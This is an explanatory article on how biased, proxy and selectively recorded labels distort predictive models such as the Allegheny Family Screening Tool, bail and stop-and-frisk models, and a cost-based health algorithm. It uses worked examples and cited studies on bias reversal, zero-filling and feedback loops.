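# Training machine-learning models on biased labels, and how to combine them with human judgment

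## What is a biased label?

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that estimates an outcome for a new case from patterns in past cases. Developers train it on labels, the recorded outcomes of those past cases, so it learns to predict whatever the labels record. Label bias is a systematic difference, across the whole population of cases, between what the labels record and what the decision is really about. It matters most when a model works alongside a professional such as a judge or a doctor, who may have the real question in mind while the model estimates something similar but not identical.

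Child-abuse hotlines are a well-studied example. Child welfare agencies in the United States receive more than 4.1 million calls a year, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), and for each one a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means opening an investigation. Since 2016, workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The worker wants to know whether the child is at risk, but according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the score reflects the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) argues against removal as a label because many children at risk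 never leave home, since an agency can often reduce the danger without separating the family. In addition, the outcome of an investigation is known only for reports that a worker chose to screen in.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use letters for the parts of any decision of this kind. The features, X, are the recorded facts given to the model. For the first version of the Allegheny tool, these were some 800 items of administrative data on each of nearly 77,000 referrals. The private information, Z, is what the decision-maker knows and the model's data lack. At a hotline, this is mostly what the caller says. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes workers who have both the call and the administrative records, and a tool that condenses only the records. The past decision, D, is the worker's choice to screen in or out. The label, Y, is the recorded value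 that the model learns to predict, here removal from the home. The construct, Y*, is what the decision is really about, here risk to the child.

People easily confuse the label, Y, with the construct, Y*. For example, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is the construct, not the label. In the county where the field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) took place, the screen that workers see is more exact because it plots the chance of removal at each score. Removal is rare there, with 3% of investigated children entering foster care within 90 days.

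The Allegheny developers had to choose between imperfect labels. The first version of their tool predicted both removal and re-referral, which is a new call within two years about a child whom workers had screened out. They dropped re-referral from later versions because it had a weaker link to serious abuse and neglect, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). One advantage of re-referral was that the label exists for children whom nobody investigated.

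### Random error and bias

A label can be wrong without being biased. The standard model of measurement writes a recorded value as the true value plus an error, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split that error into parts for labels that human annotators supply:

Y = Y* + β + ρ + σ

Here σ is situational noise, such as a slip by a tired annotator. When n independent judgments are averaged, the error from this noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The annotator's stable habits are ρ. Someone without medical knowledge who marks a true claim about vitamin D as false will make the same mistake again, and adding annotators helps only if their habits bias the labels in different directions. The last part, β, comes from the item itself. If a sentence misleads every reader in the same way, they will agree on the wrong label no matter how many of them there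 are.

A model learns the errors in its labels that do not average out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the children in families with a certain record are at risk, but 5% are removed from home. A model trained on removals in 100 such families will estimate the risk at about 5%, give or take about two percentage points. With 10,000 families, the margin falls to about 0.2 points, but the estimate stays near 5%. Testing the model on fresh cases does not expose the problem, because those cases have the same kind of label. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and others that involves imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and asking what would still be worrying. For the hotline, the remaining worries include every child at risk who stays at home.

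Noise and bias are harder to separate than the formula suggests. Chew and colleagues cite work by Gruber and others (2023) showing that even unsystematic errors in labels can bias a trained model. Suppose an outcome is true of 5% of cases, and a careless clerk flips one yes-or-no label in ten at random. The recorded rate becomes 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. It nearly triples because there are far more negatives than positives to flip. Collecting more labels in the same way would not correct the error.

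### Five sources of bias

Guerdan and colleagues name five sources of bias in labels for decision-making. Several are easier to state with potential outcomes, a notation from causal inference. Y(1) is what would happen to a family if the worker screened the report in, and Y(0) is what would happen if the worker screened it out. Each family's record can contain only one of these outcomes.

Outcome measurement error is a systematic gap between the recorded label, Y, and the outcome of interest, Y*. A label with this error is called a proxy label. Courts use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, companies use managers' reviews for job performance, and one widely used health algorithm used the cost of care for illness. The errors may go in both directions or only one. If every child removed from home really was at risk, for example, using removal as the label for risk produces no false positives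 but still misses many at-risk children.

Intervention effects arise when the decision changes the outcome. A home visit can make a child safer, and the record then shows the risk that remained after the visit. Suppose some families have a 40% chance of a bad outcome without a visit and a 10% chance with one, and workers have always visited them. The model learns 10%, and a county that mistook this for the risk without a visit would stop visiting. According to Guerdan and colleagues, *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* showed that ordinary training underestimates the risk of the high-risk people who would respond best to help. The right target depends on the decision. An agency that provides help needs Y(0), the risk without it, whereas a bank that grants loans needs Y(1), the risk of default if it lends.

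Selective labels exist only for cases in which a person made a certain decision. A court can observe whether a defendant offends on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a report can lead to a foster-care placement only if someone investigates it.

Selection bias concerns how people made those decisions. If call workers had chosen families at random, many outcomes would be missing, but the investigated families would be a representative sample of all families. Workers actually choose based on what they see in X and Z, so the records overrepresent some kinds of families and underrepresent others. If the choice depended only on X, an analyst can still compare families with the same X, provided there is overlap. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, define overlap as the condition that, for every value of X that occurs, each decision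 has a probability of at least some positive number ν. Experience can remove overlap by leading all workers to agree that a certain kind of call needs no visit, in which case the data will contain no outcomes for such calls.

Confounding arises when private information influences both the decision and the outcome. For example, a caller may describe a child's injuries, which lead the worker to screen the report in and a judge to order removal later. Among families whose files look identical, the investigated ones are then worse off than the others, so the average of Y(1) among them overstates the average for the whole group. This violates what Liu and colleagues call unconfoundedness, the assumption that D is as good as random once X is known. Their example is a judge or care worker who responds to a person's demeanour, which no database records. Standard causal methods cannot fully correct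 the bias because the variable they would need to adjust for is missing.

The last four sources all depend on a causal link from the decision to the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues discuss a laboratory task without this link, in which people estimate the number of jellybeans they see. The number stays the same whatever anyone guesses, so Y(0) and Y(1) are equal. A guess also hides no outcome, and there is nothing for private information to confound. Z can only help here, since a person who notices something missing from the model's data can improve on the model's estimate. Measurement error can still occur because it arises between Y* and Y, where the decision plays no part. For example, an annotator who rates online comments for "toxicity" doesn't change the comments but may still measure toxicity poorly.

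The rule is slightly too simple. Guerdan and colleagues concede that selection bias can cause problems whenever data is collected non-randomly. For example, a model trained only on small jars will do badly on large ones. When there is a causal link, the selection also determines which outcomes exist at all.

Laboratory research has mostly studied the easier kind of task. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people who make decisions with a model's help. In 66 of them, the experimenters treated the label and the construct as the same thing, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes. None of the 72 manipulated intervention effects. Findings from such experiments may not hold for harder tasks, such as making decisions at a hotline.

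### Four ways of combining person and model

The simplest combination is an average. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, write the joint judgment on case i as

joint(i) = w(i) × person(i) + (1 − w(i)) × model(i)

with each weight w(i) between 0 and 1. If a worker puts the risk at 60%, the model puts it at 20% and the weight is one half, the joint estimate is 40%.

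When every weight is either 0 or 1, the formula assigns each case to the person or the model instead of blending their judgments. Deferral works this way, with the model deciding some cases and passing the rest to a person. Rastogi and colleagues simulated both arrangements with ten features distributed between a person and a model. The best joint policy leaned towards blending when the two had little information in common, and towards dividing the cases when they had much in common. However, both learned from the true outcome, so the simulation does not show how a biased label would affect the choice.

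Allegheny County shows workers a score and lets them decide how much weight to give it, though high and low scores can set a default decision. Under the rules in force in 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household sets the default to an investigation, and a score of 12 or less with no child under seven sets it to no investigation. Supervisors may override either default and regularly do, and researchers have used the county's records to study how well staff use this discretion. The investigators who visit the family never see the score. This protects the label, because a removal influenced by the score would later count as evidence that the score was right.

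A fourth method brings people in earlier, by training on their past decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a model on call workers' decisions where the workers were consistent and on recorded outcomes everywhere else. Only one worker had assessed each call, so the researchers could not count agreements. They trained a second model to predict the workers' decisions, then checked whether its confident predictions rested on the decisions of many workers or just a few. The method fills in cases where overlap fails, and it can recover risks that removal does not capture. However, it assumes that consistent workers are correct. If they agree because they hold the same mistaken belief, the model learns that belief too, and the data alone cannot rule out this shared bias.

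All four aim at complementarity, where person and model together decide better than either alone. Rastogi and colleagues express it as F(joint) > max{F(person), F(model)}, where F measures the quality of decisions. F depends on which outcome the decisions are scored against. Suppose an evaluator uses a child's removal from home as the outcome. A worker who rightly sends help to an endangered child is then counted as wrong if the child stays at home, while a model that gave the child a low score is counted as right.

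### Origins

Researchers in older fields studied parts of this problem before machine learning did. In diagnostic testing, verification bias arises when doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, so estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy rest on an unrepresentative group. The economist James Heckman analysed sample selection in 1979; the textbook example is wages, which exist only for people who work. Personnel psychologists had the criterion problem, the difficulty of finding any record, such as a supervisor's rating, that captures how well someone does a job. Studies comparing human and statistical prediction judged both against the recorded outcome. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces this comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess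 tallied 21 factors for 3,000 Illinois parolees. The tally was slightly worse than prison psychiatrists at predicting success on parole and much better at predicting failure. Prisoners whom the board had refused to release had no outcome, so the comparison excluded them. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered 16 to 20 such studies, and the formula equalled or beat the clinician in all but one. Extracts in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show that nearly all of them concerned success in training, recidivism or recovery from psychosis. By 1996 there were 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favoured the clinician, although clinicians usually had more information. Grove and Meehl noticed a tainted standard in one study from 1941, in which psychiatric staff forecast the results of electroshock therapy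 and a staff meeting later judged those results. The overlap probably made the staff look more accurate, but the formula still did better. Meehl also wrote a 1955 paper with Lee Cronbach that *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) cites as a foundation of construct validity, the question of whether a measure captures the construct it stands for. Research on construct validity stayed largely separate from research comparing formulas with clinicians. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on the superiority of formulas typically assumes that the recorded outcome, Y, perfectly captures the aim of the decision, so its results show how well formulas predict Y rather than how well they serve that aim.

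## What does a model learn when outcomes are recorded only for some cases?

Selective labels, such as bail outcomes that exist only for released defendants, are common. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of them in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, lending, policing and content moderation. Developers often train only on the cases that have outcomes. Let D = 1 stand for the decision that produces an outcome, such as releasing a defendant. A model trained this way estimates E[Y | X, D=1], the average outcome among released people with features X. The court needs E[Y | X], the average if it released everyone with those features. The two can differ even if every recorded outcome is accurate (Y = Y*).

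### The selection formula

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. In court, 600 seem calm and 400 seem agitated, which the judge notices but the database omits. If all were released, 60 of the calm defendants (10%) and 200 of the agitated ones (50%) would reoffend, an overall rate of 26%. The judge releases only the calm defendants, so a model trained on their outcomes learns a risk of 10% and assigns it to all 1,000, because their records are identical. As with other biased labels, neither a larger sample nor a test on other released defendants would expose the error.

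To state this generally, let π(X) be the share of cases with features X for which D = 1. The true average combines the cases with and without outcomes:

E[Y | X] = π(X) × E[Y | X, D=1] + (1 − π(X)) × E[Y | X, D=0]

Subtracting this from what the model learns gives the error due to selection:

E[Y | X, D=1] − E[Y | X] = (1 − π(X)) × (E[Y | X, D=1] − E[Y | X, D=0])

In the bail example, this is 0.4 × (10% − 50%), or −16 percentage points. The error is zero if the judge releases everyone. It is also zero if released and detained people with the same record are equally risky on average, which is true when the judge decides by the record alone, or by the record and a coin toss. An error therefore requires private information, Z, that affects the decision and predicts the outcome. For example, a judge who favoured people in blue ties would cause no error unless wearing a blue tie predicted reoffending.

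The last term of the formula, E[Y | X, D=0], is the average outcome of people who have no recorded outcome, so the size of the error cannot be determined from the data alone. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 (4.2%) ended in default. If the bank had accepted everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 1.7% (if none of the other 5,780 applicants had defaulted) to 61% (if all of them had). Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires outside knowledge.

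Past records may not show which of two models is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are recorded for a quarter of the cases and half of those outcomes are positive. A model that always predicts "yes" and a model that always predicts "no" are then each wrong in half of the recorded cases. Mansouri measures the average of the worst errors, but the same problem arises with plain error rates. If all the hidden outcomes are negative, the "no" model is wrong in 12.5% of all cases and the "yes" model in 87.5%. If they are all positive, the two rates are reversed.

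### Bias reversal and bias inheritance

Suppose the judge releases everyone in a second group of 1,000 defendants, which has the same mix of calm and agitated people. The model learns a rate of 26% for this group and 10% for the first, although the two are equally risky. If the judge had released the calm and half of the agitated, the model would have learned 160 in 800, or 20%. The stricter the judge is towards a group, the safer its members look in the data, because the judge releases only the calmest of them.

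Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this effect bias reversal and prove it for police searches. In their model, an officer decides whether to search a pedestrian, and Y is 1 if the pedestrian is carrying contraband. The officer sees the recorded features X, the person's race R (1 for African Americans, 0 for white people) and private information Z, such as the person's behaviour. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer and each search costs c. A prejudiced officer also gains τ from searching an African American, so τ measures the prejudice. The officer searches whenever

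E[Y | X, Z, R] ≥ c − τR

which means that African Americans face a search on weaker suspicion.

The proof separates what the record shows from what the officer adds. Write μ for E[Y | X, R], the average for people with a given record and race. Write V for E[Y | X, Z, R] − μ, the extra suspicion that the private information creates. V can be positive or negative and averages zero. The officer searches when V is at least T, where T = c − τR − μ. Among the people whom officers search, the average outcome is therefore

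E[Y | X, R, D=1] = μ + E[V | X, R, V ≥ T]

More prejudice lowers the cutoff T for African Americans. Lowering the cutoff adds people with smaller values of V, so the average of V above the cutoff falls or stays the same, and so does the model's estimate. For white pedestrians, T does not depend on τ, so the estimate does not change. If τ is at least c, officers search every African American, so the average of V is zero and the model learns the correct rate, μ.

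The result changes if the developer chooses a different label. A model trained to predict the decision to search, D, estimates the probability that V is at least T. That probability rises as T falls, so the model inherits the officers' prejudice. A model also inherits the prejudice if the developer keeps everyone in the data and counts people who were not searched as carrying nothing. The label is then Y × D, and additional searches can only add finds, so the estimate for African Americans rises with the prejudice against them.

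For example, take 1,000 pedestrians with the same record, of whom 200 seem nervous and 800 do not. Suppose 30% of the nervous pedestrians (60 people) and 5% of the others (40 people) carry contraband, so the true rate is 10%. If officers search only the nervous pedestrians, 30% of searches find contraband. If they search everyone, 10% do. A model trained on search results therefore gives the group a lower risk when officers are harsher. The estimate instead rises from 20% to 100% if the model predicts the decision to search, and from 6% to 10% if it counts everyone who wasn't searched as having no contraband.

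Rambachan and Roth tested these predictions on data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which recorded over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only the stops that led to a search. The features X included age, sex, build, time and place, while the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", served as Z. On one part of the data, they fitted a model that predicted contraband from X, Z and race. On the other part, they treated a stop as unsearched if its predicted chance of contraband was below a cutoff, which differed by race. They always kept half of the searches, but raised the African American share of those from 80% to 95% to simulate growing prejudice. They then trained new models without Z. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier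 half of the population, while the models trained on the decision to search and on zero-filled outcomes placed more.

The simulated officers follow the theorem's cutoff rule by design, so the exercise shows that the effect appears in a realistic dataset of limited size, but not that New York officers chose whom to search in this way. The effect depends on officers having private information. Without it, V is always zero and prejudice has no effect on a model trained on search results. The result still holds if officers make random errors in judgment, provided the errors are unrelated to Z and Y and their distribution meets a technical condition. If the law forbids the use of race and the other features reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups can move in either direction, because some of the effect falls on white people with similar records. The theorem also assumes that officers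 report what they find. If an officer ignored contraband carried by white people, Y itself would be biased.

"Reversal" describes how the model changes as the decision-maker's prejudice changes. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether any of the models is fair, and a model can become more favourable to a group while becoming either more or less accurate. Harsher officers bring the estimate closer to the truth in the search example, from 30% to 10%, while a stricter judge takes it further away in the bail example, from 26% to 10%. Conversely, an employer who lowers the hiring standard for a group will hire some weaker candidates from it, and a model trained on their performance will rate the whole group lower.

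### Counting missing outcomes as zero

Zero-filling counts every missing outcome as a zero. Whom it favours depends on the setting, even though it looks like a cautious default. A zero-filled model learns π(X) × E[Y | X, D=1]. In the bail example, the 400 detained people are counted as if they had been released and stayed out of trouble. The model learns a rate of 60 in 1,000, or 6%, which favours the strictly treated group even more than the 10% it would learn from released defendants alone.

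In hiring, zero-filling, which counts everyone who wasn't hired as a failure, has the opposite effect. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files, but interviews would show that 200 are excellent, 300 are good and 500 are weak. If hired, 80% of the excellent applicants, 50% of the good and 10% of the weak would succeed, or 36% overall. An unprejudiced manager hires the excellent and the good, and 310 of the 500 succeed. A manager prejudiced against the group hires only the excellent, and 160 of the 200 succeed. A model trained only on the people hired learns a success rate of 62% from the first manager and 80% from the second, so it favours the group that the second manager was prejudiced against. With zero-filling, the model learns 31% and 16%, so it penalises that group.

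| Setting and outcome | True rate | Milder → harsher treatment | Trained on known outcomes | Missing outcomes counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail: reoffends | 26% | Release all → release only the calm | 26% → 10%, favours the group | 26% → 6%, favours the group |
| Search: carries contraband | 10% | Search the nervous → search all | 30% → 10%, favours the group | 6% → 10%, penalises the group |
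| Hiring: succeeds in the job | 36% | Hire 500 → hire 200 | 62% → 80%, favours the group | 31% → 16%, penalises the group |

The direction of the bias depends on whether harsh treatment increases or reduces the number of recorded outcomes, and on whether those outcomes count for or against the person. Harsh policing produces more records of something bad, and a harsh employer produces fewer records of something good. A strict judge produces fewer records of something bad, which is why the bias runs the other way in the bail example.

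Bias reversal is not always good for the employer either. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares a model that reverses a past manager's prejudice with one that inherits it. It concludes that the firm does better with the reversing model up to a certain level of prejudice, and with the inheriting model beyond that level. This fits the formula, because if a manager hired only a handful of outstanding people from a group, a model trained on them would recommend nearly everyone in it.

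Zero-filling is common in medicine. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, define it by laboratory results, so an untested patient counts as healthy. As in the bail example, the group with fewer recorded outcomes gets a lower risk score, but here a low score can deprive a sick person of care. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, simulated two groups of patients to find out when unequal testing harms a model. If the groups were otherwise alike, unequal testing did not create a gap in how well the model ranked patients within each group. A gap appeared if doctors undertested the sicker group. If they undertested the healthier group, the gap stayed very small even when they missed nearly all of its cases, because that group had few cases to miss.

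In real hospitals, testing differs modestly by race, and in both directions. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White patients at emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. After the researchers matched patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency, the gap shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. The matched gap for blood cultures, which detect serious infections, was 0.9 points, but only about 10% of patients had one, so the relative difference was larger. Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage. A zero-filled model might therefore underestimate infections in Black patients and heart damage in White patients. The study could not measure either effect,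 because nobody knows what the missing tests would have shown.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, more than half, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, usually because doctors had limited or withdrawn life support or because of another condition, such as organ failure. Earlier researchers often counted such patients as bad outcomes. According to Shen and colleagues, the resulting models largely learn when doctors limited or withdrew treatment rather than which patients could have recovered.

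### When a kind of case has no outcomes at all

If private information plays no part in which cases get labelled, the standard correction is reweighting, which gives each labelled case a weight of 1/π(X). Suppose judges release 80 of 100 defendants with short records and 20 of 100 with long ones, and that 10% of those with short records and 40% of those with long ones reoffend if released. The released group then contains 8 + 8 reoffenders among 100 people, a rate of 16%. Reweighting counts each released person with a short record 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each with a long record 1/0.2 = 5 times. This gives 10 + 40 reoffenders among 200 people, the correct rate of 25%. A model flexible enough to estimate the rate for each kind of record separately would not need the weights, but an overall average does, and a simpler model may.

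The correction requires overlap. If judges release nobody with a long record, π(X) is zero for those defendants, so the weight is undefined and there are no recorded outcomes to apply it to. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that overlap is usually missing with selective labels, even if the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. The people whose decisions determine which outcomes are recorded are trying to predict those same outcomes, so they all decide the easiest cases the same way. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

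A model will still score the kinds of cases that have no recorded outcomes, by extending the pattern it found in other cases. To test how badly this can fail, De-Arteaga and colleagues altered data from the Allegheny hotline so that workers screened in only the calls they were almost certain to investigate, and no other call would have led to a child's removal. A model trained on the investigated calls gave poor predictions for the calls workers had confidently and correctly screened out. Testing the model only on investigated calls did not reveal the failure. In the real data, the model gave fairly low scores to the calls workers confidently screened out, and there were few such calls. Extrapolation seems to have done little harm there, though without outcomes for those calls, the model and the workers could both be wrong.

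Private information and lack of overlap are separate problems, and an exact answer requires assuming that neither is present. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, gives exact results only if outcomes are missing at random given X and every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Where decision-makers have private information, it gives a range of possible values. Narrowing such a range requires extra data or further assumptions.

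### Feedback from deployed models

Once an organisation acts on a model's predictions, the model influences which outcomes its successor will learn from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes this loop from one in which a decision changes the outcome itself, as when a prediction of death leads doctors to stop life-saving care. Because human decision-makers often disagree, the organisation sees outcomes for many kinds of case. A model with a fixed cutoff treats identical records identically, so if nobody overrides it, the organisation sees no outcomes for records on the wrong side of the cutoff.

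Suppose a court in the bail example releases everyone with a predicted risk below 20%. The first model gives all 1,000 defendants a risk of 10%, so the court releases them, and 260 reoffend. The next model learns the true rate of 26%, so the court detains everyone with that record, including the 600 calm people whom the judge would have released. The court then records no more outcomes for this group. If a new jobs programme later cut reoffending in half, the court would never see the change in its data. It can correct errors that lead to release but not errors that lead to detention, because it observes outcomes only for the people it releases.

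Repeated retraining on such data can lead to a very bad model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an example of a lender whose applicants all repay. A single feature is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest, and the model has one adjustable weight, which can range from zero to a maximum B. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero. However, a lender that starts with any positive weight accepts only applicants with +1. All of them repay, so retraining pushes the weight to B, the value furthest from the best one, and the lender keeps rejecting 90% of its good customers. The example is artificial, since the model is too simple to represent that everyone repays, but it proves that retraining can go wrong even when the population doesn't change.

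Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a more realistic lender that retrained its model 400 times on batches of 100,000 applicants, whose credit scores responded to its decisions. Training only on accepted applicants produced a different model than complete data would have, and adding data from earlier rounds barely helped. A "doubly robust" estimator, which combines reweighting with a model of the outcomes, was extremely inaccurate, possibly because the lender's fixed cutoff had removed the overlap between accepted and rejected applicants that the method needs.

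The best-known proof of runaway feedback concerns predictive policing, in which a model chooses where to send patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) represent the data as an urn with one ball for each crime recorded in area A or area B. Each day, the model draws a ball at random and sends the only officer to that area. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball for that area goes into the urn. When the areas have equal crime rates, each area's share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting data, so the model never learns that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B gets all the patrols in the long run, although a split in proportion to the crime rates would give it about 52%.

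However, the imbalance may take a very long time to develop. Apart from early luck, B's ball count grows in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1, the ratio of the two crime rates. From an equal start, B would have twice as many balls as A only after A's count had grown about a thousandfold. Reports from residents also weaken the loop, because they come in no matter where the officer goes. If the model weights reported and discovered crimes equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B about 54% of patrols, close to the correct 52%. The loop is most dangerous for offences that police discover mainly by looking for them. In an earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac of drug policing in Oakland, California, a predictive system repeatedly sent officers to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true rate of drug use.

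Recent work suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive policing was on average more accurate and less biased than hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with many past crimes, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the feedback sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods. Such a loop amplifies whatever imbalance the first records contain, which in Baltimore did not always disadvantage Black residents.

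Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about retraining models that influence the outcomes they predict, such as a recommendation system that makes the items it promotes more popular. If the outcome also has a part that the model does not affect, such as an item's intrinsic quality, Hardt argues that retraining tends towards that stable part, even if the model's own influence is much stronger. This result applies to outcomes that a model changes. It is less reassuring when a model hides outcomes, because a rejected applicant adds no signal of any kind, and the lender with one adjustable weight goes wrong even though its applicants never change.

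Ordinary monitoring may miss the damage. A 2025 review, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, cites a study of hospital data in which repeated updates could raise a model's false-alarm rate while a standard measure of how well it ranked patients appeared stable. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates about credit models. Methods for filling in the outcomes of rejected applicants can raise accuracy over a cycle of retraining while recall, the share of actual positives that the model catches, collapses.

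At the Allegheny hotline, a low score can set the default to no investigation, so fewer outcomes are recorded for low-scoring families. When supervisors override that default, some of those outcomes are still recorded, which helps preserve overlap for the next version of the model.

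## What does a model learn when its label is a stand-in for what matters?

Complete records can still mislead. An insurer knows what every member's care cost last year, so a model that predicts cost has no missing outcomes. But a programme for seriously ill patients needs to find people who are ill, and cost is only a proxy for that. Any proxy label can be written as the construct plus an error, e:

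Y = Y* + e

A model trained on Y estimates the average label for people with features X, which has the same two parts:

E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[e | X]

The last term is the part of the error that the features predict. It does little harm if it is the same for everyone. For example, a hospital whose records understate every patient's needs by $2,000 would still rank its patients correctly. But if the error varies with the features, a model can predict Y better by learning the error too. More data, more features and greater flexibility all help it do so.

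Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 severely ill patients each need $20,000 of care a year and 200 mildly ill patients each need $10,000. Half of each group has good access to care and receives all of it. The other half has poor access and receives 40%. A model trained to predict the cost of the care each patient receives (the label) from diagnoses alone predicts the average for each group, $14,000 for the severely ill and $7,000 for the mildly ill. A second model also uses where patients live, which reveals their access, and predicts every patient's cost exactly. If a programme gives its 200 places to the patients with the highest predicted costs, the first model selects only severely ill patients. The second model ranks mildly ill patients with good access ($10,000) above severely ill patients with poor access ($8,000), so although it predicts the label perfectly, it gives half of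 the places to patients who need less care.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals and insurers choose patients this way for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, prediction tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools. They had its scores, inputs and label for the primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White.

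The tool uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. At this hospital, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The researchers compared the scores with patients' later costs and with how ill they were, as measured by chronic conditions, laboratory tests and blood pressure.

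The tool was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

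The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. In the formula, e was lower for Black patients. Leaving race out of the features did not remove the bias, because a tool that predicts cost accurately will underestimate the needs of people who receive less care.

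To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predictions, among patients not used in training.

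| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Training on cost instead of illness raises the share of costs that the model captures by about a third and lowers the share of illness it captures by almost a third. Someone who compared the models only on total costs would choose the one that does worst on illness.

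The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it measured the change in scores, not any change in patients' health.

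Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

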